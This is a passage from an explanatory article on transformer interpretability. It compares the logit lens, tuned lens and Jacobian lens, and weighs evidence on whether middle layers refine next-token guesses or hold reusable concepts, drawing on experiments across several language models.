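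The researchers sampled ten of these fixed vectors per layer, computed which 30 tokens each one favoured most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The top tokens for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and those for another included "which", "whose" and "whom". In a 12-layer GPT-2, the students assigned 37% of the top tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, the figures were 55% and 23%.

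Geva and colleagues then looked at how tokens reach first place, using the ten strongest vectors in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When a token rose to the top and stayed there, the largest addition to its score averaged 8.5, compared with 4.0 for tokens that lost first place. The average addition to the losing tokens was close to zero. It seems that feed-forward layers mostly work by promoting tokens, and that a leading token usually falls because others overtake it. In the last few layers, however, some vectors strongly lowered the leading token's score.

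The researchers showed that these vectors affect the output by intervening on them. They picked ten that favoured words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activity at a high value. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

This account works less well for whole layers. In GPT-2, the students could assign only 12% of the top tokens of a complete feed-forward output to a concept, leaving out function words and punctuation. It is also unclear whether a vector that favours "coffee", "tea" and "soda" together represents a guess at the next token. It might instead record that the text is about drinks, which would be useful at many later positions too.

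### Linear shortcuts to the output

A layer's state may contain a good guess in different coordinates from the last layer's. To test this, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted a matrix A for each layer that minimised the average of

‖A h_ℓ − h_L‖²

where h_L is the last hidden state at the same position. They used 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and one random position from each. They then multiplied new states by A and applied the unembedding as usual.

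In the 48-layer GPT-2, the top token from early layers matched the model's final choice 28% to 45% of the time and was among the model's final top ten 62% to 82% of the time. Up to layer 44, the shortcut matched the final choice more often than direct decoding did, by over 20 percentage points.

The map receives a single state and can't attend to other words, so everything it uses must already be in that state. But some of the map's success may come from the current token alone, because a linear map could learn many word pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". An early match with the output therefore doesn't prove that the early layers computed anything.

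### Where the logit lens fails

By then, researchers knew that the plain logit lens was unreliable outside GPT-2. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it failed on GPT-Neo, an open model of similar design, unless the lens included the model's final layer. Even with this change, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the 2.7-billion-parameter version before layer 21. A commenter on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* noticed that the model's embeddings are nearly all the same large vector plus a small difference, an example of how differently two similar models can arrange their vectors.

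In BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the lens often returned the current token in more than half of the layers. This is the opposite of what nostalgebraist had seen in GPT-2.

The lens can be biased even when its top tokens look sensible. Belrose and colleagues applied it to GPT-Neo 2.7B, averaged its probabilities over a large sample of text, and compared them with the average of the model's own output. At most layers the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the average outputs of the 160-million and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by just 0.0068 bits. Such a predictable bias makes it hard to interpret the lens's outputs as a series of improving guesses, because much of the change from layer to layer may come from the lens itself.

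### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as a remedy, makes two changes. The logit lens assumes that later layers add nothing, but their average contribution may be far from zero, so the tuned lens adds a constant vector *b*. Layers may also use different directions for the same information, so it first multiplies the state by a matrix A. There is a separate A and *b* for each layer:

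TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A h_ℓ + *b*)

In the "cat" example, suppose the layers after layer 10 add (1, 0) on average over many texts. Adding this constant to the state (0.5, 0.5) gives (1.5, 0.5), which is closer to the true final state, (2, 0.5).

| Token | Logit lens at layer 10 | With the constant added | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| ran | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
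| the | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

If layer 10 instead stored the evidence for "sat" in the second number and the evidence for "ran" in the first, A could swap them back.

To fit A and *b*, the researchers freeze the model and minimise the KL divergence between its output p and the lens's output q:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

This is zero when the two match. In the example, adding the constant reduces it from 0.33 to 0.03. Training takes 250 steps and starts with A as the identity, so the tuned lens initially equals the logit lens. The target is the model's own output rather than the actual next token, because a probe trained on the actual token could learn facts about language that the model hasn't learned.

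Applying the lens at every layer gives a series of predictions that Belrose and colleagues call the prediction trajectory. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, these predictions tended to move smoothly towards the final output, with perplexity falling from layer to layer. Perplexity was also much lower than with the logit lens. A map trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers, so the coordinates seem to change gradually with depth.

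The refinement view predicts that the lens's score will improve smoothly from layer to layer, but this improvement alone is weak evidence for the view. The lens is trained to match the model's output, so its score should improve whenever a layer makes relevant information easier to extract. That information might be a guess at the next token, or it might be the subject of the sentence and the topic of the paragraph, which the lens then uses to produce a guess.

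### Does the model use what the lens reads?

Belrose and colleagues tested whether their lens relies on information the model does not use. They searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the model's states by replacing the component along each one with its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that had larger effects on the lens also tended to have larger effects on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction with a large effect on the lens and little effect on the model.

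A direction could still affect the lens's output and the model's output in different ways. So they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with those from an unrelated text, and compared how the two outputs changed. In Pythia 160M, the changes were more similar in later layers than in earlier ones, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These checks make it unlikely that the tuned lens mostly picks up irrelevant information. They are least convincing in the early layers, where the claim that the model already has a guess is most surprising. They also can't distinguish a guess from information that is later used to make one. If a direction encodes that the subject is plural, erasing it would make "are" less likely in both outputs, even if that layer had no prediction about the verb.

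### When later layers make the guess worse

Belrose and colleagues tested BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models on prompts containing examples with wrong answers. Accuracy on the new question peaked at an early layer and dropped to chance by the last layer. This seems to count against the view, because if each layer improved the prediction, the last layer's prediction would always be the best. Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that after several wrong labels, another wrong label may well be the most likely next token, so the later layers could be improving the prediction while making the answer worse.

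That answer doesn't cover the results of *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), which tested language models on sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes with known next-token probabilities. A tuned lens on intermediate layers came closer to the true probabilities than the model's own output did, even though the lens was trained only to match that output. In this case the later layers made the next-token prediction itself worse. These sequences are very different from ordinary text, so the final layers may be making adjustments that usually help but don't here.

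### Early guesses are mostly common words

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) examined the early guesses by running tuned lenses on GPT-2, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At Pythia's first layer, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens over 75% of the time, compared with about 33% at the last layer. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early choices and nearly all of the first layer's choices outside the hundred most frequent tokens.

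The researchers call this "guess-then-refine". In the first layers, attention has had little chance to gather context, so the best guess is a word that is common everywhere. But a tuned lens would give the same result if the state contained no useful information. The lens would then do best by ignoring the state and using *b* to reproduce the model's average output, which favours words like "the".

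Gupta and colleagues argue that if training the lens caused the effect, it should appear at every layer, since every layer's lens has the same loss. This isn't convincing, because a lens would need to fall back on common words only where the state is uninformative, mainly in early layers. Their experiment is better evidence. They retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a much rarer word. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers.

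So the frequency of "the" in the lens's training probably doesn't explain the result. However, they changed the weight of only that word. The other common words kept their full weight, and if their output vectors are similar to that of "the", those words could have raised its score too. The logit lens, by contrast, shows mostly rare tokens in early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failures in those layers, which is plausible, but it means that the early guesses appear only after a trained translation.

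The evidence for the later stages depends less on the lens. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens showed the permitted answers (A, B, C and D) reaching the top of the predictions in roughly the first half of the network, and the model then choosing among them. To test this, the researchers took a question about whether a review was positive or negative and copied the state at its answer position into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. In three of the four models, the lens predicted roughly where this change happened.

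### Do harder tokens take more layers?

If layers refine a guess, easy tokens should settle in earlier layers. Gupta and colleagues found that words such as "the" and "a" first became the top guess around layer 5 in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. "City" is also easy to predict once "New York" is in the text. In Pythia, the first token of a correct three-token answer such as "New York City" appeared around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

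Part of this pattern would arise anyway, because a lens that starts by favouring "the" will be right early whenever the answer is "the". The evidence is weaker for whole questions. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) found that models settled on wrong answers slightly later than on right ones, but most of the correlations were below 0.3. Csordás, Manning and Potts found that the depth of processing didn't increase for more complex inputs. So the layer at which a guess stabilises is related to how predictable the token is, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much reasoning the guess took.

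### Information the model doesn't express

Both lenses decode states through the unembedding, which the model has to learn. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens before the model has learned it in *Learning to Read Out*. They call information "available" if a linear probe can read it from the hidden state, and "natively expressed" if the model's own unembedding gives the right answer a higher score than a wrong one.

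One of their tests used prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the model should prefer "are" to "is". They examined the last hidden state in public copies of Pythia 6.9B from 32 points in its training. After 512 training steps, about 0.4% of the total, a probe could classify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's own choice between the verbs was at chance. The researchers also tried unembeddings from other points in training, except the final one, and none did better.

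The model's choice between "are" and "is" depends only on the component of the state along the difference between their output vectors. Suppose that difference is (1, 0), and the state is (0.3, 2) after a plural subject and (0.3, −2) after a singular one. A probe can separate the two states perfectly using the second number, but the model has the same preference in both cases. The model starts to get the answer right when training changes the states or the output vectors so that the difference between the states lines up with the difference between the output vectors.

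The delay is between stages of training, not between layers. It still matters for the refinement view because it shows that a state can contain exactly what the next prediction needs without being readable as a guess. In He and colleagues' experiments, the gap mostly closed later in training. When they trained small models from scratch, a higher learning rate for the unembedding closed it sooner and had little effect on the final loss.

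Fully trained models can also get a question wrong when the right answer is readable from their hidden states. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested for this on questions that models had answered wrongly. The right answer was readable in 23% to 42% of cases with the logit lens, 33% to 43% with a tuned reader and 27% to 31% with a trained probe. A probe trained on random labels gave 10% to 15%, so chance explains only part of this. The three methods often disagreed about which answers were readable, so the result depends on the choice of reader.

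### What a successful readout proves

A successful lens, like a successful probe, shows that a state contains information but not that the model uses it. *PatchLens* (2026) also points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

A very accurate readout can be misleading. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared probes on a network that tracks the state of a hidden Markov model. An ordinary least-squares probe accurately recovered the network's estimate of that state, but moving the network's hidden state along the probe's directions had almost no effect on the output. Adding a penalty for large weights made the probe's error more than ten times larger, but moving the hidden state along the new probe's directions changed the output mostly as expected.

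The choice between lenses involves a similar trade-off. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested which lens best identifies the layer where adding a vector to the hidden state changes the output most. In Gemma 2 2B, the tuned lens made the middle layers much more readable, but the plain logit lens generally better predicted where adding a vector would work. The paper's explanation is that the added vector acts through the same unembedding that the logit lens uses.

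A tuned lens can also hide how the model reached a prediction. Given the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a middle layer might hold "Lennon" as a step towards "Ono". The lens is trained to show "Ono" as early as it can, so its predictions across layers could look like a gradually improving guess even if the model looked up two facts in sequence.

Both lenses convert a layer's state into scores for the next token, so they may not show a feature that only later positions need. Researchers look for such features with other tools, including the Jacobian lens, which also accounts for a state's effects on later outputs. In 2020 nostalgebraist cautioned that the logit lens shows only some of what the model is doing, and chose the name "lens" for that reason.

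## The view that middle layers hold concepts for later use

The rival view is that the middle layers work out concepts that many later steps might use. The simplest argument for this view comes from how models recall facts.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a model completes with "basketball".

1. At "Jordan", the model combines two features, "the current token is Jordan" and "the previous token is Michael".
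2. Feed-forward layers at the same position respond to this combination by adding what the model knows about Michael Jordan, including "basketball" and "Chicago".
3. At "of", attention retrieves the fact that the sentence calls for.

At step 2 the causal mask hides the rest of the sentence, so the model can't determine that it will need the sport. The next word after "Jordan" is probably something like "was" or "scored", not "basketball" or "Chicago". Looking everything up early still makes sense, because every later position can then use whatever is relevant.

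A defender of the refinement view could reply that knowing about basketball makes "scored" a slightly better guess, which may be partly why the model looks it up. But the model stores enough information to name the sport several tokens later, and it hardly needs that much to improve its guess at the next verb.

Nanda also argues that widely used concepts should have consistent directions. Any basketball player's name should activate the concept "basketball", which many circuits might use, so it is efficient for all of them to write and read the same direction at a given layer. If only one circuit reads what another writes, the two can use a direction that no others share. Some of the circuits that use "basketball" make the model output that word, so the shared direction should have some connection to the word's output vector. Researchers can therefore look for concepts through their effects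 on the output.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. This tool estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, at the same position or any later one.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. The entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which output number i rises as input number j rises. Here the input is the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ, and the output is the last layer's state at position t′. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens from text resembling pretraining data:

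J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

They then use the result in place of all the later layers:

JLens(h_ℓ) = W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, this is the logit lens.

Suppose the state at "Jordan" after a middle layer is (1, 0, 2), the output vector of "was" is (1, 0, 0), and that of "basketball" is (0, 1, 0). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "was" a score of 1 and "basketball" a score of 0, and the third number affects neither. Now suppose later layers at "of" copy the third number into the second place, where it raises the score of "basketball". If "Jordan" and "of" are the only two positions, this effect is 0 at "Jordan" and 1 at "of", so it averages 0.5. If the first number affects only the prediction at "Jordan", its average effect is also 0.5. Applying J to the state then gives a vector that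 starts with 0.5 and 1, so the J-lens ranks "basketball" above "was".

The researchers average J over a thousand unrelated texts rather than computing it from the prompt under study. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to output a word with how the model is using that word in that prompt. Averaging keeps the general tendency. It also gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, the matching row of W_U J_ℓ, which the researchers call the token's J-lens vector.

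### What it finds that the other lenses miss

Nanda explains that because the tuned lens is fitted to the model's output, it picks up both what a state already holds and what the model is about to work out from it. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off further inferences.

The last section suggested that a tuned lens might skip "Lennon" and go straight to "Ono". Gurnee and colleagues found a similar skip in Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a two-step question whose answer is "red". From 38% of the way through the network onward, the tuned lens showed "red" at every layer. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". "Mars" did appear in some tuned-lens readouts, but below the predictions of the answer.

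They also built six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known intermediate concept that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the other lenses in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and word associations and substantial for translation, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in two of the sets.

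The lenses ranked differently at predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every layer, and the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. These results show that the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best reveal the steps towards it. They don't show that the middle layers lack a next-token guess, since the tuned lens recovers one from the same states.

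The comparison also casts doubt on the tuned lens's readouts at early layers. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the lens's learned matrix was almost the identity. When the researchers removed the constant that the lens adds, its readouts became nearly the same as the logit lens's, which are noise at those layers. The tuned lens's advantage there came from this constant, which is the same for every input. If this holds for other models, the common words that Gupta and colleagues saw in early layers may reflect the lens more than the model's internal states.

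### How much do later positions matter?

"Basketball" is unlikely to be the next token after "Jordan" but could plausibly appear later. Nanda therefore expects the J-lens to beat the logit lens mainly because it includes effects on later positions.

An appendix to the paper by Gurnee and colleagues tests this with two versions of the lens, one using only the effect at the same position and the other using only later positions. They call the results "fairly consistent" across versions. But Nanda argues that the same-position version only mildly outperforms the logit lens, so later positions explain the rest of the gap. The scoring may understate the same-position version's advantage, because an intermediate concept counts as found if it appears at any layer. The logit lens therefore gets full credit for finding a concept late, while the researchers say that even the same-position version is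 better in earlier layers.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B, an open model. They counted the layer-position pairs at which an intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten tokens.

| Effects included | Average of six tasks | Two-step facts | Translation | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 18.71 | 16.58 | 40.07 | 12.82 |
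| Same position only | 17.07 | 13.28 | 33.61 | 12.75 |
| Later positions only | 15.02 | 16.75 | 30.44 | 6.24 |

Later positions clearly help with two-step facts, as the Jordan argument predicts, but add almost nothing in arithmetic. On average, the same-position version loses less than a tenth of the full count. Yan and colleagues didn't include the logit lens, so we can't tell from their results how much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from later positions. Their results do show that a lens can find many of these concepts without using later positions.

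The same-position Jacobian averages over many texts, including some where "Mars" is the next token. The direction that predicts "Mars" in those texts can also represent Mars as a step towards "red" in others. A state can therefore decode to a word without predicting that the word comes next, so the top token from any lens may not be the model's guess at the next token.

A better average may matter more than the choice of positions. When Yan and colleagues kept only the 20% of position pairs with the strongest effects, the count rose from 18.71 to 22.14. Most of the strong effects were within one position or between nearby positions, or involved a few positions that influenced many others or were influenced by many.

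### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5, numbered by depth from 0 to 100. They found little readable content before about layer 38, lasting concepts from there to about layer 92, and mostly next-token predictions after that. Four statistics support this division.

| Statistic | Before layer 38 | Layers 38 to 92 | After layer 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
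| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence of the top token | Near chance | Peaks | Falls towards chance |
| Dimensions the J-lens vectors span | Few | Most | Rises again |

Next-token accuracy is how often the lens's top tokens include the token the model ranks first. Excess kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of scores. It is 0 for a normal distribution and about 95 for a hundred scores of which one is 10 and the rest are 0. A high value means that the lens singles out a few words. Persistence is how often the same token tops the readout at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions. It should be higher for a topic than for a next-token guess, which should usually change from one position to the next. The last statistic is low when the vectors for all the words lie in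 a small subspace, where the lens can't separate them well.

The researchers also compared how J-lens vectors are arranged at different layers by checking whether the same pairs of words had similar vectors from one layer to another. Layers resembled others in their own band more than those in other bands. The researchers caution that sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries between bands look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually.

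In one experiment, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange" across a range of middle layers, then changed in the last few layers to the next token, "edly". When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the top token moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" before it changed to "edly". In both cases, the middle layers held something that wasn't in the sentence and wouldn't come next.

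Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. After the model had read a few animals in a list of 80, its middle layers held nearly all the animals in the list, including ones it hadn't reached. The researchers take this as a representation of the category. But they examined the states at the commas, where another animal is the obvious next token, so a set of next-token guesses would look much the same.

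Claude Sonnet 4.5 has had a lot of training beyond next-token prediction. But Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model from before that later training, and it already had these representations and used them. Next-token prediction is therefore enough to produce them, even though they aren't next-token predictions.

### Replacing one concept with another

To test whether the model uses the concepts in these readouts, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of two J-lens vectors in a state. If a state contained 3 units of the "Soccer" vector and 0.5 of the "Rugby" vector, they changed it to 0.5 of "Soccer" and 3 of "Rugby" and left the rest of the state unchanged.

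In the first test, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They made the swap at every position, choosing a replacement that wasn't among the model's ten most likely answers. The replacement reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. This isn't very surprising, because a word's J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes the model say the word.

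The researchers recorded the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about" each concept, then subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They approximated the resulting vector with 16 J-lens vectors, which captured only 6% to 7% of its variance. Swapping this part brought the replacement concept into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The remainder was originally almost four times as long, but the researchers scaled both parts to the same size. The test therefore measures how strongly each kind of direction affects the answer, not how much each contributes at its natural size.

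Two-step questions are a stronger test because the concept is never the answer. For example, neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer, "8", contains the word "spider". Swapping the model's internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 such questions, a swap made the expected new answer the top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

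Nanda considers an explanation with no intermediate step. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might retrieve a general sense of Frenchness from "champagne", retrieve "capital city" in parallel, and add them to get "Paris". Swapping "France" would then work only because its vector overlaps with that of "Paris", and swapping "Paris" directly should work at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which is consistent with the model finding the country before the capital.

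As in the first test, the researchers split other representations of the intermediate concepts into a J-lens part and a larger remainder, this time on 90 questions. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-lens components at their original values for the rest of the run. The remainder therefore seems to affect the answer mainly by changing the J-lens part in later layers.

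If these directions are shared, as Nanda argues, one swap should work in many tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the readout, especially numbers. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them in directions that don't match their J-lens vectors.

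### What ordinary prediction does without them

Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens components from the middle layers at every position, using bands of layers of different widths. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to almost zero, while predictions on ordinary text changed much less at most positions. If the middle layers mostly refined a next-token guess, removing these components should have damaged prediction everywhere.

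Some of this robustness comes from the experiment's design. The researchers didn't remove any token that was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so any good guess a middle layer already held stayed in place. The experiment therefore can't show that such guesses are absent or unimportant. The contrast with the two-step questions is still informative, because the same exemption applied to them.

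The model also kept its scores on answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Its translations, summaries and sonnets got much worse. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it could put intermediate results in the text instead of holding them in its states. In ordinary text, the next-token predictions that changed often depended on something unstated, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

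A test with Spanish text separates the two kinds of processing more directly. The researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it read a question about a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The representation of "Spanish" was readable in both cases, but the model relied on it only for the first task. It must have used other information about the language to continue the passage.

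### What the lens leaves out

The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can't directly show a concept that takes two or more tokens to express. The concepts it shows therefore depend partly on the tokenizer. The vocabulary of Qwen 3.6 27B, for example, includes single Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Nanda and two collaborators found these in the readouts for puns, crossword clues and lines that might or might not be poetry. Subtracting their directions made the model less likely to recognise the pun or the poem, although this result is preliminary. An English-centred model might represent the same idea without having a single token for it, so the J-lens couldn't show it directly. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related.

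The model can use information that does not appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 text with lines of a fixed width, and it broke its own lines in about the right place without any numbers appearing in the lens. Numbers did appear when they asked it for the length of a line.

The J-lens also accounts for little of what is in a state. In the middle band, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, and they never explain more than 10% of the variance beyond what random vectors would. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show why this says little about their importance. For a direction *v* of length 1, the strength of the lens's response is a product:

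‖J*v*‖ = size of effect × consistency across positions × consistency across contexts

The size of the effect is how much a small change along *v* alters the last layer on average. The other two factors range from 0 to 1 and are low when effects point in different directions and cancel out. None of the three depends on how much the states vary along *v*, so a low share of variance doesn't count against the swap results. It does limit the claim about content, because although the middle layers hold concepts, most of the variation in their states is something else, much of it apparently grammar and bookkeeping.

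The same formula explains what kind of concept the lens favours. If a direction raises the score of "Chicago" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it, even though it changes the score every time. Averaging over positions also favours lasting information, such as a topic, over information that changes with each word. The persistence statistic is therefore weaker evidence for the middle band, because the lens was likely to find persistent content in any layer where it worked.

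More generally, all four statistics depend on the lens. It may show nothing in the first third of the network because there are no such concepts there, or because one matrix can't approximate so many later layers well. Yan and colleagues found that the lens's approximation errors do grow with distance from the output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations.

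They have one measurement that doesn't use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings. They then measured where the hidden state lay on the line between the states that each country alone would produce. In early layers, its position followed the weights, so a 60–40 mixture gave a state somewhat closer to the first country's. From around layer 38, the state was nearly always close to that of one country or the other. So something does change at the lower boundary, but this doesn't show that earlier layers lack usable concepts.

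### Replications on other models

Nanda and the same collaborators repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens fitted on 25 prompts. They found intermediate concepts in translation and misspelled words, and swapping them worked in translation. Swapping the item the model had thought of had a weak effect in the expected direction. The bands were less distinct, with four or five overlapping groups of layers instead of three. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes in the setup or to a weaker model.

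On the two-step questions, which matter most here, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the Frenchness explanation remains possible for this model. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy because they used pairs, such as France and Paris, that a model can connect in one step. Nanda still considers the core claims replicated. That seems fair for the claim that the lens finds meaningful concepts in another company's model, but the evidence that a model computes with them in sequence still comes mainly from Claude.

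The J-lens can work on a smaller model, at least in one example. In *J-Space*, Louapre (2026) ran a version of the spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The J-lens's top token was "spiders" at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

The J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. In the small version (124 million parameters), it ranked the model's own next token lower at all 11 layers tested. In the medium version (355 million), it ranked that token lower at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other. This is unsurprising, since the J-lens also comes last on this measure in Sonnet 4.5, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The J-lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, which is more troubling because effects on later tokens are part of what it measures.

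The first GPT-2 lens was fitted on only 30 texts, compared with 1,000 for Claude, but this probably doesn't explain the failure. Refitting on 150 texts changed little, and in Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on only ten prompts beat both alternatives at finding intermediate concepts. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that a lens fitted on a single prompt shows the broad difference between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also processes images. Unusually large values at the start of a text seem to be part of the problem in GPT-2. Leaving out the first positions improved the J-lens's early-layer ranks up to 20-fold, though the lens still lost at every layer.

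Model size may matter more. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how 23 language models from five families arrange the J-lens vectors of the same 1,456 words. Agreement between families rose with model size up to about a billion parameters, then levelled off. Both GPT-2 versions are well below that size, so their J-lens vectors may be less orderly.

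No one looked for intermediate concepts in the GPT-2 test, so its results provide little evidence about whether larger models hold concepts in their middle layers. The results are still a good reason not to rely on the J-lens in small models or treat it as a better logit lens for every purpose.

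## At what depth the hidden state turns towards the next token

Both views accept that a last-layer state is used only to predict the next token at its own position. They disagree about how early in the network a state begins to resemble that prediction. If every layer refines a guess, the next token should become readable early and then grow clearer. If the middle layers hold concepts for later use, the change should come late, and states well past the middle of the network should still contain information useful to later positions.

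### Decoding every layer

Lys and colleagues looked for the layer at which a hidden state stops resembling the current token and starts resembling the next one. They applied the logit lens to every layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open 26-layer model from Google. The model uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, so the lens can show either token. One of their texts, a Wikipedia article about the Fourier transform, contains the words "musical chord into the intensities of its".

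| Layers | Decoded at "chord" | Decoded at "intensities" | Decoded at "its" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | chord | intensities, myself | its |
| 7–9 | chord | itself | its |
| 14–17 | itself | itself | "####", feveral |
| 18–20 | into | itself, of | constituent |
| 21–26 | into | of | constituent, component |

The lens returns the current token in the early layers, the next token or something like it in the late layers, and often neither in the layers between. On 1,000 sequences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the lens's top five tokens began to include the next token more often than the current one around layer 17, about 65% of the way through the network.

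The count includes only predictions that match the next token in the text. At "musical", for example, the lens showed "musical" up to layer 20 and "instrument" after that. The hidden state had turned towards a plausible next token, but this wasn't counted because the text continued with "chord".

To avoid depending on a top-five cutoff, Lys and colleagues also used two continuous measures. One was the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the embedding of each token. The other was the state's position on the line from the current token's embedding *c* to the next token's embedding *n*:

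position = (*h* − *c*)·(*n* − *c*) / ‖*n* − *c*‖²

This measure is 0 if the state equals the current token's embedding and 1 if it equals the next token's. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B shifted in a similar way to Gemma, but at different depths. In a model with separate input and output matrices, the result also depends on which matrix the two token vectors come from.

### What the lens misses in the middle

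Many of Gemma's middle-layer readouts were meaningless, such as "lenker", "AddTagHelper" and "BoxDecoration". They show only that the state doesn't align with the output vector of any sensible token. The state could hold a concept, a next-token prediction in other coordinates, or the current token in directions that the unembedding doesn't pick up. In other models, the tuned lens finds next-token predictions at similar depths. The crossover therefore marks where the next token becomes readable through the unembedding, which may be well after the model has formed a prediction.

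A crossing can also mean little if both rates are low. If 6% of states decoded to the current token and 7% to the next token, the curves would have crossed, but 87% of states would decode to neither token.

The position measure has a similar weakness. Suppose *c* is (1, 0, 0) and *n* is (0, 1, 0). The state (0, 0, 7) is orthogonal to both, but its position is 0.5. A position of 0.5 can therefore mean that the state contains a mixture of both tokens or neither. The cosine similarities would distinguish these cases, since both would be zero in the second.

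A single crossover layer also averages over tokens that turn at different depths. In the example, "chord" decodes to "into" from layer 18, while "intensities" doesn't consistently decode to "of" until layer 21. Gupta and colleagues' tuned-lens results show a similar spread, with common words settling well before nouns and verbs.

### Weakening the residual path

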